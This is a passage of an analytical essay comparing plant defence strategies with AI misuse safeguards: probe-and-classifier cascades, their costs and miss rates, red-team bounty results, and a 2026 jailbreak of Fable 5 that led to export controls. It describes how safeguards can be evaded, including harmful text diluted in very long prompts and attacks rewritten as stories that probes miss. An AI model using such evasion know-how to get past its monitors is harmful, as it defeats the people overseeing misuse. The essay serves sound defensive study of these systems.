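The scores are logits, which are positive when a detector rates harm as more likely than not and negative when it rates harm as less likely. Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a combined score above zero (an invented cutoff). If the probe gives 3 and the main classifier gives −2, the combined score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, and the system blocks the exchange even though the main classifier's score alone would have let it through. If the probe gives only 1, the combined score is −0.35 and the answer continues. The probe therefore both sorts the traffic and contributes to the final decision.

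The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but it has to score unfinished ones. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may become dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe assigned the highest probability of harm. This let the probe rate the opening as harmless without a penalty, but heavily penalised confident false alarms.

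### What the cascade costs

Let *c*₁ be the cost of running the cheap detector on one exchange, *c*₂ the cost of running the main classifier on one, and *e* the escalation rate, the share of exchanges that the cheap detector passes on. Every exchange incurs *c*₁, and a share *e* of them also incurs *c*₂, so the average cost is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

This is the earlier formula for a triggered defence, *s* + *pr*, with the main classifier as the response.

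Before they used a probe, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two classifiers, a main one and another about a third its size. The smaller classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the main one. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for 0.33 of that, or 77%, which matches the share they report.

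The always-on small classifier therefore used more than three-quarters of the computation. Halving its computation would have saved 38% of the total, while halving the escalation rate would have saved only about 12%. The researchers cut it by more than half by replacing the classifier with a probe. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. With *c*₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, average computation falls to 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

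With a probe in front, nearly all the remaining computing depends on the escalation rate, so doubling the rate roughly doubles the computing needed. Even at the doubled rate, the system would need only a quarter as much computing as the two-classifier cascade.

The formula fits one other published figure less well. The two-classifier cascade cut computing by a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a more efficient main classifier and other engineering. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the screening, while the formula predicts 2.3. The sizes and shares are approximate, which may explain the gap.

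### What the cascade can miss

Saving computing this way has a price. The main classifier never sees an exchange that the probe does not escalate, so the share of attacks that the cascade stops is

(share of attacks escalated) × (share of escalated attacks then blocked).

The cascade can stop only the attacks that its low-compute probe escalates to the main classifier. If the probe escalates 950 of 1,000 attacks, the main classifier can stop at most 950. If it blocks 98% of those, it stops 931.

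False-alarm rates multiply in the same way, which helps the defender. The system escalates 5.5% of traffic and refuses 0.05%, so it refuses fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges. In most of the others, the user never learns that the main classifier ran.

The two stages therefore need very different thresholds. By Orrock and colleagues' rule, the probe's threshold should be low, because a needless escalation wastes only a little computing, while a missed attack gets through for good. In the two-classifier cascade, the researchers set the small classifier to escalate the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's own test data. The second stage's threshold has to be much higher, because a false alarm there denies a user an answer.

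A cascade can still do better than the main classifier alone. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe and classifier together let through fewer attacks than the classifier alone at the same refusal rate, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe limits how many attacks the cascade can catch, but that limit is high when the probe is sensitive.

Ragweed's tiers differ from a classifier cascade in two ways. Its small molecules are themselves a defence, because they slow an insect down before the damage is bad enough to trigger the hairs and tannins. A probe only passes the exchange on to the main classifier. More importantly, the hairs and tannins do not depend on the small molecules to detect an attack. If a caterpillar tolerates chlorogenic acid, it keeps eating until the damage passes the breakpoint, and the hairs and tannins then increase.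 In a cascade, the main classifier does not run if the probe misses the attack.

An AI company can't easily copy the plant here, because the damage happens outside its systems. A leaf that has lost 40% of its area is evidence that the earlier defences were not enough, but the company gets no comparable evidence when a user leaves with dangerous instructions. The closest equivalent is that the probe scores the exchange throughout the answer, so an attack that gets past it in the opening lines may still trigger it later.

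### Red-team results

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version of the system, with a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. The testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues called a method a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as complete as an unprotected model's.

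| System | Computing, with the original pair as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and main classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

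The reduction in compute is by far the most certain result. The final system needs less than 4% of the compute that the original pair needed, and no plausible measurement error would change that.

The improvement in robustness is less certain than the table makes it look, because the last rate rests on one discovery. If the final system had been as easy to break as the two-classifier cascade, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none nearly half the time. Even if it had been as weak as the original pair, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The campaigns also differed in which Claude models the systems guarded, and the researchers replaced four of the eight questions along the way. It is reasonable to conclude that the final system is no weaker than its predecessors, but more data is needed to show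 that it is the strongest of the four.

The final system also refused more exchanges than the two-classifier cascade, about 0.05% compared with about 0.036%. The probe may be responsible, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Their headline comparison is with the 2025 system, which refused 0.38%, but their table gives 0.073% for their own rebuilt version of that system, which makes the improvement much smaller. All these rates include refusals of any real attacks, so they are not false-alarm rates.

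Testers in the reward programme spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that got all eight answers at the required level of detail. The programme's testers had not found one for the two-classifier cascade either, but outside experts did, with a great deal of effort and automated tools. The programme's result is therefore weak evidence that the final system has no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks even when the classifiers were sound, so every extra stage gives engineers another connection to check.

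### Google's and OpenAI's versions

Google DeepMind built a cascade to detect cyberattacks, with a different rule for what to pass on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. It sends only the uncertain prompts in between to a language model, which then decides alone.

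They tested this on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. The probe alone did almost as well as using that model as the classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The cascade matched the language model's accuracy at about a fiftieth of its cost. Since the probe is nearly free, the cost formula implies that the cascade passed only about 2% of prompts on to the language model. Passing on about 8% gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

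"Error" here depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are very rare and the researchers almost never wanted to flag an ordinary user. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions less weight than misses. Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice for biology when it launched Fable 5. The same architecture can be strict or lenient, depending on how mistakes are weighted.

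The tests also exposed a weakness that matters for any cascade that starts with a probe. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts (more than 900,000 tokens on average), because the harmless text diluted the score of the harmful part. If escalation had depended on such a probe, very few of these attacks would have reached the main classifier. A redesigned probe that uses the highest score from any short stretch of text missed 3%. It still missed 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Google has since put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini.

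OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra first uses fast classifiers for the easier task of checking whether a conversation is about a restricted subject, either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, the conversation goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a model trained to identify which kind of threat, if any, an answer falls under and to block high-risk answers.

| System | What the cheap detector looks for | What it passes on | What happens next |
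|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cascade | Signs of harm in the exchange | Everything above a threshold, about 5.5% of traffic | The combined score decides |
| Google's cascade, as tested | Signs of a cyberattack in the prompt | Unclear cases only, about 8% at the best setting | The language model decides |
| OpenAI's monitor | A restricted subject | Everything on the subject | The safety reasoner decides |

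An attacker can probably disguise a bad purpose more easily than a subject, so a detector that looks only for the subject should miss fewer attacks. But it also escalates every harmless conversation on the subject. This hardly matters for most users, but for a security firm *e* may be close to 1, and the detector then adds more computation than it saves.

For its riskier uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's activations. If they detect signs that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs, then resumes or blocks it. Innocent users wait only a moment, so this is about the least disruptive response any company has described.

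SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. A lower threshold for refusal would produce both changes, although the gain in correct refusals is large enough that better detection may have contributed.

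### Safeguards in series and in parallel

The stages of a cascade work in series, because the system blocks a request only if the lightweight detector escalates it and the later check confirms the problem. A model's trained refusals and its external classifiers work in parallel, because either one can stop an answer on its own. Suppose two safeguards each catch 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are unrelated. In series they catch 81% of attacks and block 0.01% of harmless requests, while in parallel they catch 99% and block about 2%.

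SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which the parallel arrangement mattered. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the model before its release in November. An early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, which earlier models had refused. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them all. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set even without the classifiers.

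The classifiers had masked a fault in the model's training, and a test of the complete system would not have revealed it. This arrangement resembles ragweed more than a cascade does, because each layer can stop an attack by itself. The masked fault shows why a company has to test its layers one at a time, since it may otherwise believe it has two working safeguards when it has only one.

### From fallback to suspension

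Companies also use graded responses, from mild to severe, after a detector fires. These responses resemble ragweed's traits more closely than the detectors do, because even the mildest gives some protection.

| Response | What an innocent user loses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause while a check runs | A moment | Nothing new, if the check is right |
| Fallback to a weaker model | The difference between the two answers | Whatever the weaker model allows |
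| Block | The whole answer | Rephrase and try again |
| Stricter rules for the account | Many borderline answers | Ask for help that the stricter rules still allow |
| Suspension or ban | The service | Open another account or go elsewhere |

The threshold rule also applies to each step of such a ladder. Let *o* be the odds that a flagged request is an attack. A company should move up a step when *o* times the extra harm prevented exceeds the extra loss to an innocent user.

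Suppose switching a request to a weaker model costs an innocent user $1 and prevents $1,000 of harm if the request is an attack. The switch is worthwhile if the odds of an attack are better than 1 to 1,000. Blocking the request costs the user $4 more and prevents the $100 of harm the weaker model could still have done, so it needs odds of 1 to 25. Suspending the account costs a further $500 and prevents $1,000 of future harm, so it needs odds of about 1 to 2. With these invented numbers, the company switches to the weaker model on slight suspicion, blocks on moderate suspicion and suspends only when it has strong evidence.

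The order depends on each step's cost relative to the protection it adds. If the weaker model could do $4,000 of harm with the same request, blocking would be worthwhile at the same odds as the fallback, and the fallback would serve no purpose. The same principle seems to explain why ragweed leaves rutin out of its response to beetles, since the compound takes few resources to make but doesn't work against them.

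Anthropic's treatment of Opus 5.5 mostly fits this reasoning. The company passes flagged requests to weaker models, which it evidently considers safe enough to answer many of them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Opus 4.8 also applies its own safeguards, so the most dangerous requests can be passed to a weaker model and then blocked. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or send it to a weaker model themselves.

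Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked, with no fallback to a weaker model. Anthropic does not give a reason, but a fallback would presumably expose the weaker model's reasoning, and few legitimate users need a word-for-word copy. Asking Claude to explain an answer does not trigger the block.

A fallback can also outlast the request that caused it, because the flagged message stays in the conversation and may set off the same classifier again if the user switches back to the stronger model. One false alarm can therefore keep someone from using the better model for the rest of a long task, unless they edit the message or start a new conversation. This added disruption means that a threat must be more likely to justify the fallback.

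OpenAI escalates its safeguards for accounts as well as for single requests. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may review it in more depth with automated tools and sometimes by hand. It can then add monitoring, move the account to stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access, withdraw the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

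The evidence for these steps is often repeated behaviour, such as repeated attempts to chain several exploits together. Repetition is a good cue when the flags are independent, but a virologist can collect as many flags as an attacker through ordinary work. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and may catch valuable defensive work.

A ban can also cut off innocent people when a company builds a product on OpenAI's models and serves thousands of customers through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so it can act against one person without cutting off the others.

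Approved security professionals start with looser safeguards under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. The company measured the effect on tasks that involve writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, so for this kind of work the ordinary safeguards amount to a permanent block that defenders can get past only by proving their identity.

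## Harm done before the response arrives

A defender that escalates its response in stages gives the attacker time at each stage. Lag here means the time between the start of an attack and an effective response. *Bringing Fundamental Insights of Induced Resistance to Agricultural Management of Herbivore Pests* measures it from the moment the plant recognises the attack, but the earlier starting point makes more sense for AI because a company may discover misuse weeks after it began.

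Perfect detection does not remove the delay before a defence takes effect. Vig and Kerkhoff point out in *Modeling caterpillar responses to inducible plant defenses* that many herbivores can strip a plant bare within days. A plant that detects the first bite every time but needs a week to build up its toxins may have no leaves left to protect. It would need to produce toxins faster or store some in advance.

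### Fast and slow responses to a growing attack

Shudo and Iwasa (2001), in *Inducible defense against pathogens and parasites*, modelled a host with two possible responses to an invader, which differ in how well they suppress the invader's growth, how much they damage the host, and how long they take to become fully effective.

The best defence in the model is the one with the smallest total loss. Part of the loss is damage from the invader, which is proportional to its abundance added up over time, so ten invaders for one day do as much damage as one invader for ten days. The rest is loss from the defence itself, which is proportional to how strongly the host responds.

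Shudo and Iwasa prove that there is exactly one best combination of the two responses, and that a host making small improvements cannot get stuck at a worse one. Depending on the parameter values, the best choice may be the fast response alone, the slow one alone, or both. The host should rely more on the fast response when the invader multiplies quickly, when it arrives in large numbers, or when the other response is much slower.

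*Which strategy the organism's defense system should adopt* (Shudo, 2005) describes the choice between making defensive proteins after infection and storing them beforehand. If the host waits, the pathogen multiplies until the host has made enough protein, but proteins stored beforehand may go to waste.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the invader's growth matters. Suppose an invader starts at one unit and each unit does one unit of damage a day. Once the response takes effect, the invader's abundance halves every day. A permanent defence causes a loss of one unit in a season without an attack, and it is the better choice when the share of seasons with an attack exceeds *c*/(*c* + Δ).

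| Lag | Damage if the invader's numbers stay level until the response | Damage if they double daily | Permanent defence is better above (level) | Permanent defence is better above (doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.4 | Never better | Never better |
| 2 days | 3.4 | 10.1 | 33% | 10% |
| 5 days | 6.4 | 90.9 | 17% | 1.1% |

Even with the error-free detector in this example, an invader that keeps doubling does 63 times as much damage when the response lags by five days as when there is no lag, and a permanent defence becomes worthwhile even if attacks come in just over one season in a hundred. Fast growth and slow responses both favour permanent defence.

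### Why the first attack has to raise the risk of another

Ito and Sakai (2009) found a stricter condition in *Optimal defense strategy against herbivory in plants*. Their model plant has two parts, and a signal from one can switch on defences in the other. The plant can defend itself permanently, only after damage, or never.

If herbivores remove little tissue, the plant does best with no defence, because defensive compounds slow its growth. If they remove more and attack is likely, permanent defence is best. If they remove more but attack is unlikely, triggered defence is best only if a first attack makes further attacks more likely; otherwise, the plant does better with no defence.

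This sounds odd at first, since an attack seems like an obvious reason to start defending. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A triggered defence can't prevent the first loss, because it starts only afterwards.
2. Everything it saves must therefore come from later attacks.
3. If the risk has not changed, the plant faces the same choice after the first attack as before it. It can give up some growth for protection, or accept the risk.
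4. If protection was worth the lost growth at that risk, the plant should have had it from the start. If it wasn't, the plant should still do without it.

In symbols, let *b* be the loss that the defence prevents in an attack, *c* the cost of defending for one period, and *ρ*₀ and *ρ*₁ the risk of attack per period before and after the first attack. Defending pays when the risk exceeds *c*/*b*, so waiting for the first attack makes sense only if

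*ρ*₀ < *c*/*b* < *ρ*₁.

If defending uses 1 unit of resources and prevents a loss of 10 units, it is worthwhile when the risk of that loss is above 10%. A plant whose risk rises from 5% to 40% after the first bite should wait for that bite before defending itself. A plant whose risk stays at 5% should never defend itself, and one whose risk stays at 20% should always do so.

Ito and Sakai attribute the result to herbivore behaviour, in particular whether herbivores stay near a plant and attack it repeatedly. But the same inequality can hold if the first bite only reveals a risk that was already there. In the earlier example based on Åström and Lundberg's model, the risk was 0.1 in half the years and 0.9 in the rest. If several attacks are possible within a year and the plant has no cue to which kind of year it is, the estimated risk of a first attack is 0.5. After one attack, a high-risk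 year is nine times as likely as a low-risk one, and the estimated risk of another attack rises to 0.82.

The third step might not hold for a real plant. A plant that has lost half its leaves may need the remaining ones more than before, so protecting them could become worthwhile even if the risk is unchanged.

### Seconds, days and weeks

Neither model is about AI, but both help explain which late responses are worth having. The fastest late response is a classifier that stops an answer while the AI is still writing it. Ito and Sakai's condition holds easily here, because an answer that starts out dangerous will probably stay dangerous. But the user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen. The first two steps of a ten-step procedure may be useless, but if the whole secret is one word, the user has all of it once that word appears. OpenAI's method avoids this by pausing a risky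 answer and holding back the text during a check.

Offline monitoring acts hours or weeks after the conversation. Closing an account at that point helps only if the attacker would have come back, so it doesn't stop someone who needed a single answer. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says that the 30-day data retention behind this monitoring has hurt it with customers.

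Retraining a classifier after someone reports a jailbreak usually takes even longer, but it is worthwhile if other people would have used the same technique. A jailbreak posted online can spread between users much as a pathogen multiplies, so its rate of spread is a fairly direct counterpart to Shudo and Iwasa's pathogen growth rate.

The value of a late response also depends on how the harm builds up. Suppose one attacker uses a model to write 100 fraudulent messages a day for 100 days, and each message does $100 of harm, for a total of $1 million. Another attacker wants a dangerous design that the model can give in one answer, and that design also leads to $1 million of harm. Suppose also that every safeguard in the table always detects both attackers.

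| Response | Harm prevented, fraud | Harm prevented, dangerous design |
|---|---|---|
| Stops each answer before it is usable | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Closes the account after one day | $990,000 | $0 |
| Blocks the technique after 20 days | $800,000 | $0 |

Even the slowest response prevents four-fifths of the harm in the fraud case. In the design case, a response after one day is no better than one after 20, and more accurate monitoring would not help, because only a safeguard that acts before the answer is usable can prevent any of the harm.

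The zeros apply to a single attacker. If ten people would have used the same technique at even intervals over the 100 days, blocking it after 20 days would still stop about eight of them. This helps if each could do only limited harm, but very little if the first could start an epidemic.

Disclosure can also be irreversible while the harm is still preventable. Nobody can take back a description of a software flaw, but defenders can fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. Defenders have no comparable fix for instructions that make a virus more dangerous. Late responses are therefore more useful in cybersecurity than in biology, where the case for blocking a topic in advance is stronger.

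### The suspension of Fable 5

A company can also respond to a jailbreak by taking the whole model offline. This is quick and works against every attack, but all users lose access to the model. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when the US government put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reconstruct the first days. The later dates come mainly from Anthropic.

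| Date (2026, US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners |
| By 11 June | Amazon researchers find a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon tells Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
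| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all users |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without a solution |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces the retrained classifier |
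| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The bypass was available to the public for a little over three days. The government got the models taken offline about a day after Jassy's call. Without the government's order, Anthropic would probably have left Fable 5 running while it retrained the classifier, and the bypass would have stayed usable for longer. Once the model was offline, the engineering work could prolong the outage, but nobody was exposed to the bypass in the meantime.

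The controls lasted 18 days. It is unclear how many of those days the engineers needed, because Anthropic's account gives no date for when the new classifier was finished. *Fable's return and fallout*, from deeplearning.ai, reports that the controls were lifted after Anthropic had put the new safeguards in place, so the retraining was probably necessary for Fable 5's return.

The need for a new classifier was probably not the only reason the models stayed offline. The classifier was for Fable 5, but Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design, also stayed offline until the government approved its partial return. The order also reflected concerns that no classifier could resolve. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited possible use by China or Russia. Semafor's *White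 House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to fears that a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

The conditions for lifting the controls also went beyond engineering. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Negotiating these commitments may have taken longer than the retraining.

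The legal form of the order widened the outage. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well.

### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic argues that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were few, minor and already known. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic reports that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic considers the bypass to fall within the classifier's safety margin. It also argued that recalling models over findings this narrow would essentially halt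 new releases across the industry.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

Officials described a much worse problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that David Sacks, an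 adviser to President Trump, accused the company of putting the consumer model ahead of safety. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

The public evidence on the severity of the bypass favours Anthropic. The company named the weaker models that could do the same things, a claim other researchers can test, and an outside expert who read the report agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The officials have not published comparable evidence that the bypass gave access to Mythos-level abilities.

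The government had a reason to act quickly even if the bypass later proved minor, though. On 11 June officials had a warning from a major technology company about a model that Anthropic considered dangerous without safeguards. If the worst interpretation of that warning had been right, waiting for a retrained classifier could have allowed irreversible harm. That risk can justify a pause of hours or days while people test the technique on other models. It is a much weaker argument for 18 days, particularly as Anthropic had published its main comparison with other models by the end of the first day. Worries about Chinese access might have justified a longer suspension, but they needed separate evidence.

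The retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding work. In Shudo and Iwasa's terms, these false alarms are the damage that a response does to the host. A company under pressure to finish quickly has less time to train a classifier to allow harmless requests, so a shorter lag may mean more false alarms.

### Severity as a guide to speed

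Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, came out of this dispute. The company is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores to get its level:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
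- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find the technique?

Assessors can raise the result, for example if the jailbreak combines dangerously with another one or if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it.

Anthropic says that the last two questions measure how quickly a jailbreak can become a real-world problem. They play a similar role to the growth rate in Shudo and Iwasa's model, although Anthropic does not draw on biology. Raising the score when a fix will take a long time also fits the model, in which a slower late response calls for a larger early response.

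The company plans to use the scale to decide how fast to act. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. This should shorten the delay between a report and the first response, which may matter more than faster retraining if a temporary block can hold until the model is retrained.

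The scale would not necessarily have settled the argument in June. As in the Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools rates zero, whatever the answers to the other questions. The Amazon bypass would have rated at or near zero on Anthropic's account, but high on the officials' account. They disagreed about how far it took an attacker beyond existing tools, which is the scale's first question, so both sides would have needed the same test results before the scale could help them.

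The scale also works less well for harm that is complete at the first disclosure. A secret, laborious jailbreak that yields one catastrophic result would score low on three of the four questions. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise the level when a single output is severe enough, for example when it reveals a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. But if the output has already reached an attacker, a higher rating can only speed up the repair of that software, and confirming the rating also takes time.

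## Memory, readiness and shared warnings

A defender can shorten its response lag by preparing before an attack. Many plants do this after a warning, such as slight damage or airborne chemicals from a wounded neighbour. Biologists call this priming. A primed plant responds faster or more strongly when an attack comes, without switching on its full response beforehand.

Priming speeds up a triggered defence, so it differs from a weak permanent one. If a plant's full response is 100 units of toxin, a weak permanent defence might keep 20 units in its leaves at all times and never make more. An ordinary triggered defence might go from almost nothing to 100 units within six days of the first bite. Priming might shorten that to three days, still with almost nothing in the leaves before the bite. According to Kessler and Mueller, plants store the warning as working copies of defence genes, as signalling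 compounds, or as chemical changes to their DNA and its packaging.

### What readiness costs a plant

In *Costs and benefits of priming for defense in Arabidopsis*, van Hulten, Pelser and colleagues (2006) compared priming with full defence in thale cress. They primed some plants with a low dose of the chemical BABA and switched on the full defences of others with a high dose of BABA or with a second chemical, BTH. They also grew one mutant that is always primed and another whose defences are always on.

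Without disease, the primed plants grew a little more slowly than untreated ones but produced as many seeds. Full defence strongly reduced both growth and seed production. The always-primed mutant was only slightly less fit than normal plants and did much better than the mutant with its defences always on. Neither chemical treatment harmed a third mutant that cannot respond to salicylic acid, a hormone that controls much of a plant's response to disease. The losses therefore came from the defences and not from chemical poisoning.

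Priming protected plants infected with a bacterium or a downy mildew almost as well as full defence did. The primed plants were also fitter than both the unprepared plants and the fully defended ones.

In the same experiment, priming reduced the relative growth rate by up to 27% and full defence by 39–44%, according to *When does it pay off to prime for defense?* (Douma, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2017). Douma and colleagues expect plants with close competitors to lose more, because a small early setback grows over the season. They also cite a barley study in which priming was beneficial only when disease pressure was high.

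*Different Pathogen Defense Strategies in Arabidopsis*, a review, claims that priming does not reduce a plant's fitness, which seems too strong. In a field experiment reported in *Costs of plant defense priming*, researchers exposed tall goldenrod to the scent of male gall flies, whose larvae make the plant form galls. The primed plants grew more shoot but less rhizome, the underground stem from which goldenrod produces clones. The loss of rhizome was about half that found in earlier work on plants with galls. Judged by rhizome alone, priming is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a gall by more than 50 percentage points. Priming may also make galls less harmful or protect against other insects, so the required reduction could be smaller.

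### Why plants relax slowly

Some forms of priming fade quickly, because the plant breaks down the stored gene copies and hormones. Others last much longer. Kessler and Mueller cite work in which thale cress passed priming on for up to two generations. Worrall, Holroyd and colleagues (2012), in *Treating seeds with activators of plant defence generates long‐lasting priming of resistance*, treated tomato seeds with jasmonic acid, BABA or both. Plants grown from seeds treated with jasmonic acid were more resistant than usual, so a signal that reaches a seed can still affect the grown plant.

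A longer memory is not always better for a plant. In Douma and colleagues' simulation, based partly on black mustard, a plant needs six days to build up its defences, and staying primed uses resources every day. The best length of time to stay primed depends on when herbivores are likely to arrive and how fast they eat. A late warning helps less, since one day's notice can save at most one day of the build-up. Ecologists rarely report how often herbivores arrive on individual plants, so it is hard to say whether real plants stay primed for the right length of time.

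Plants switch their defences on quickly but relax them slowly. Orrock and colleagues suggest this is because a past attack is good evidence about future risk. A plant that relaxes too early may be attacked while undefended, which is worse than wasting some resources by relaxing too late. Their explanation fits the earlier result that waiting for a first attack before switching on defences makes sense only if that attack raises the estimated risk of another.

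In an example with invented numbers, full defence uses 1 unit of a plant's resources a day and saves 10 units if insects attack that day. Priming uses 0.1 and saves 4. Full defence is best when the daily risk of attack is above 15%, priming is best between 2.5% and 15%, and doing nothing is best below that. If a bite raises the risk to 40%, the plant should switch on full defence at once. A quiet day is weaker evidence of safety than a bite is of danger, so the risk falls more slowly than it rose. If it halves every five quiet days, the plant should keep full defence for about a week, stay primed until day 20, and then relax completely.

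Slow relaxation may also have a simpler cause, since a plant can't easily take back the materials in some of its defences.

### Warnings from neighbours

Kessler and Mueller describe a field experiment in which researchers clipped sagebrush growing near coyote tobacco. The tobacco detected the scent of the damaged sagebrush and became more resistant to insects. Ecologists reported this as one of the first cases in nature of a plant responding to scent from a damaged plant of another species.

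Later chemical analysis found that the scent alone did not make the tobacco produce more of any defensive compound, but it did make the plant accumulate copies of defence genes. When insects attacked, the primed plant made more of the proteins that interfere with their digestion, and made them sooner.

This may not matter much in the wild. Over most of their shared range, sagebrush and coyote tobacco have different herbivores, and the few they share do very little damage. A wounded sagebrush is therefore poor evidence that the tobacco is in danger. Kessler and Mueller argue that priming suits such a weak cue, because the plant loses little if no insect comes. But a weak cue also limits the benefit, and the tobacco's response may be a by-product of a general ability to detect wounded plants.

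Tall goldenrod grows in dense stands, where an attack on one plant is a better sign of danger to the next. Scents from damaged goldenrod directly raise some of its neighbours' chemical defences as well as priming them. The kind of signal depends on how much the plants gain from sharing it. Where herbivores are common, damaged goldenrods give off similar scents that the whole population can use. Where researchers have removed herbivores, natural selection favours more private signals that fewer neighbours can use.

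### What AI companies remember about users

The shortest memory in Anthropic's system lasts for one conversation. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. Because the user can do this at any time, the memory does little to restrain an attacker.

Account memory lasts longer. Anthropic says it is "factoring in a range of account trust signals" so that its safeguards block fewer legitimate requests, but it does not name the signals. OpenAI applies wider monitoring and broader refusals to higher-risk accounts. The monitoring resembles priming because an innocent user may not notice any difference, whereas the refusals restrict the user immediately.

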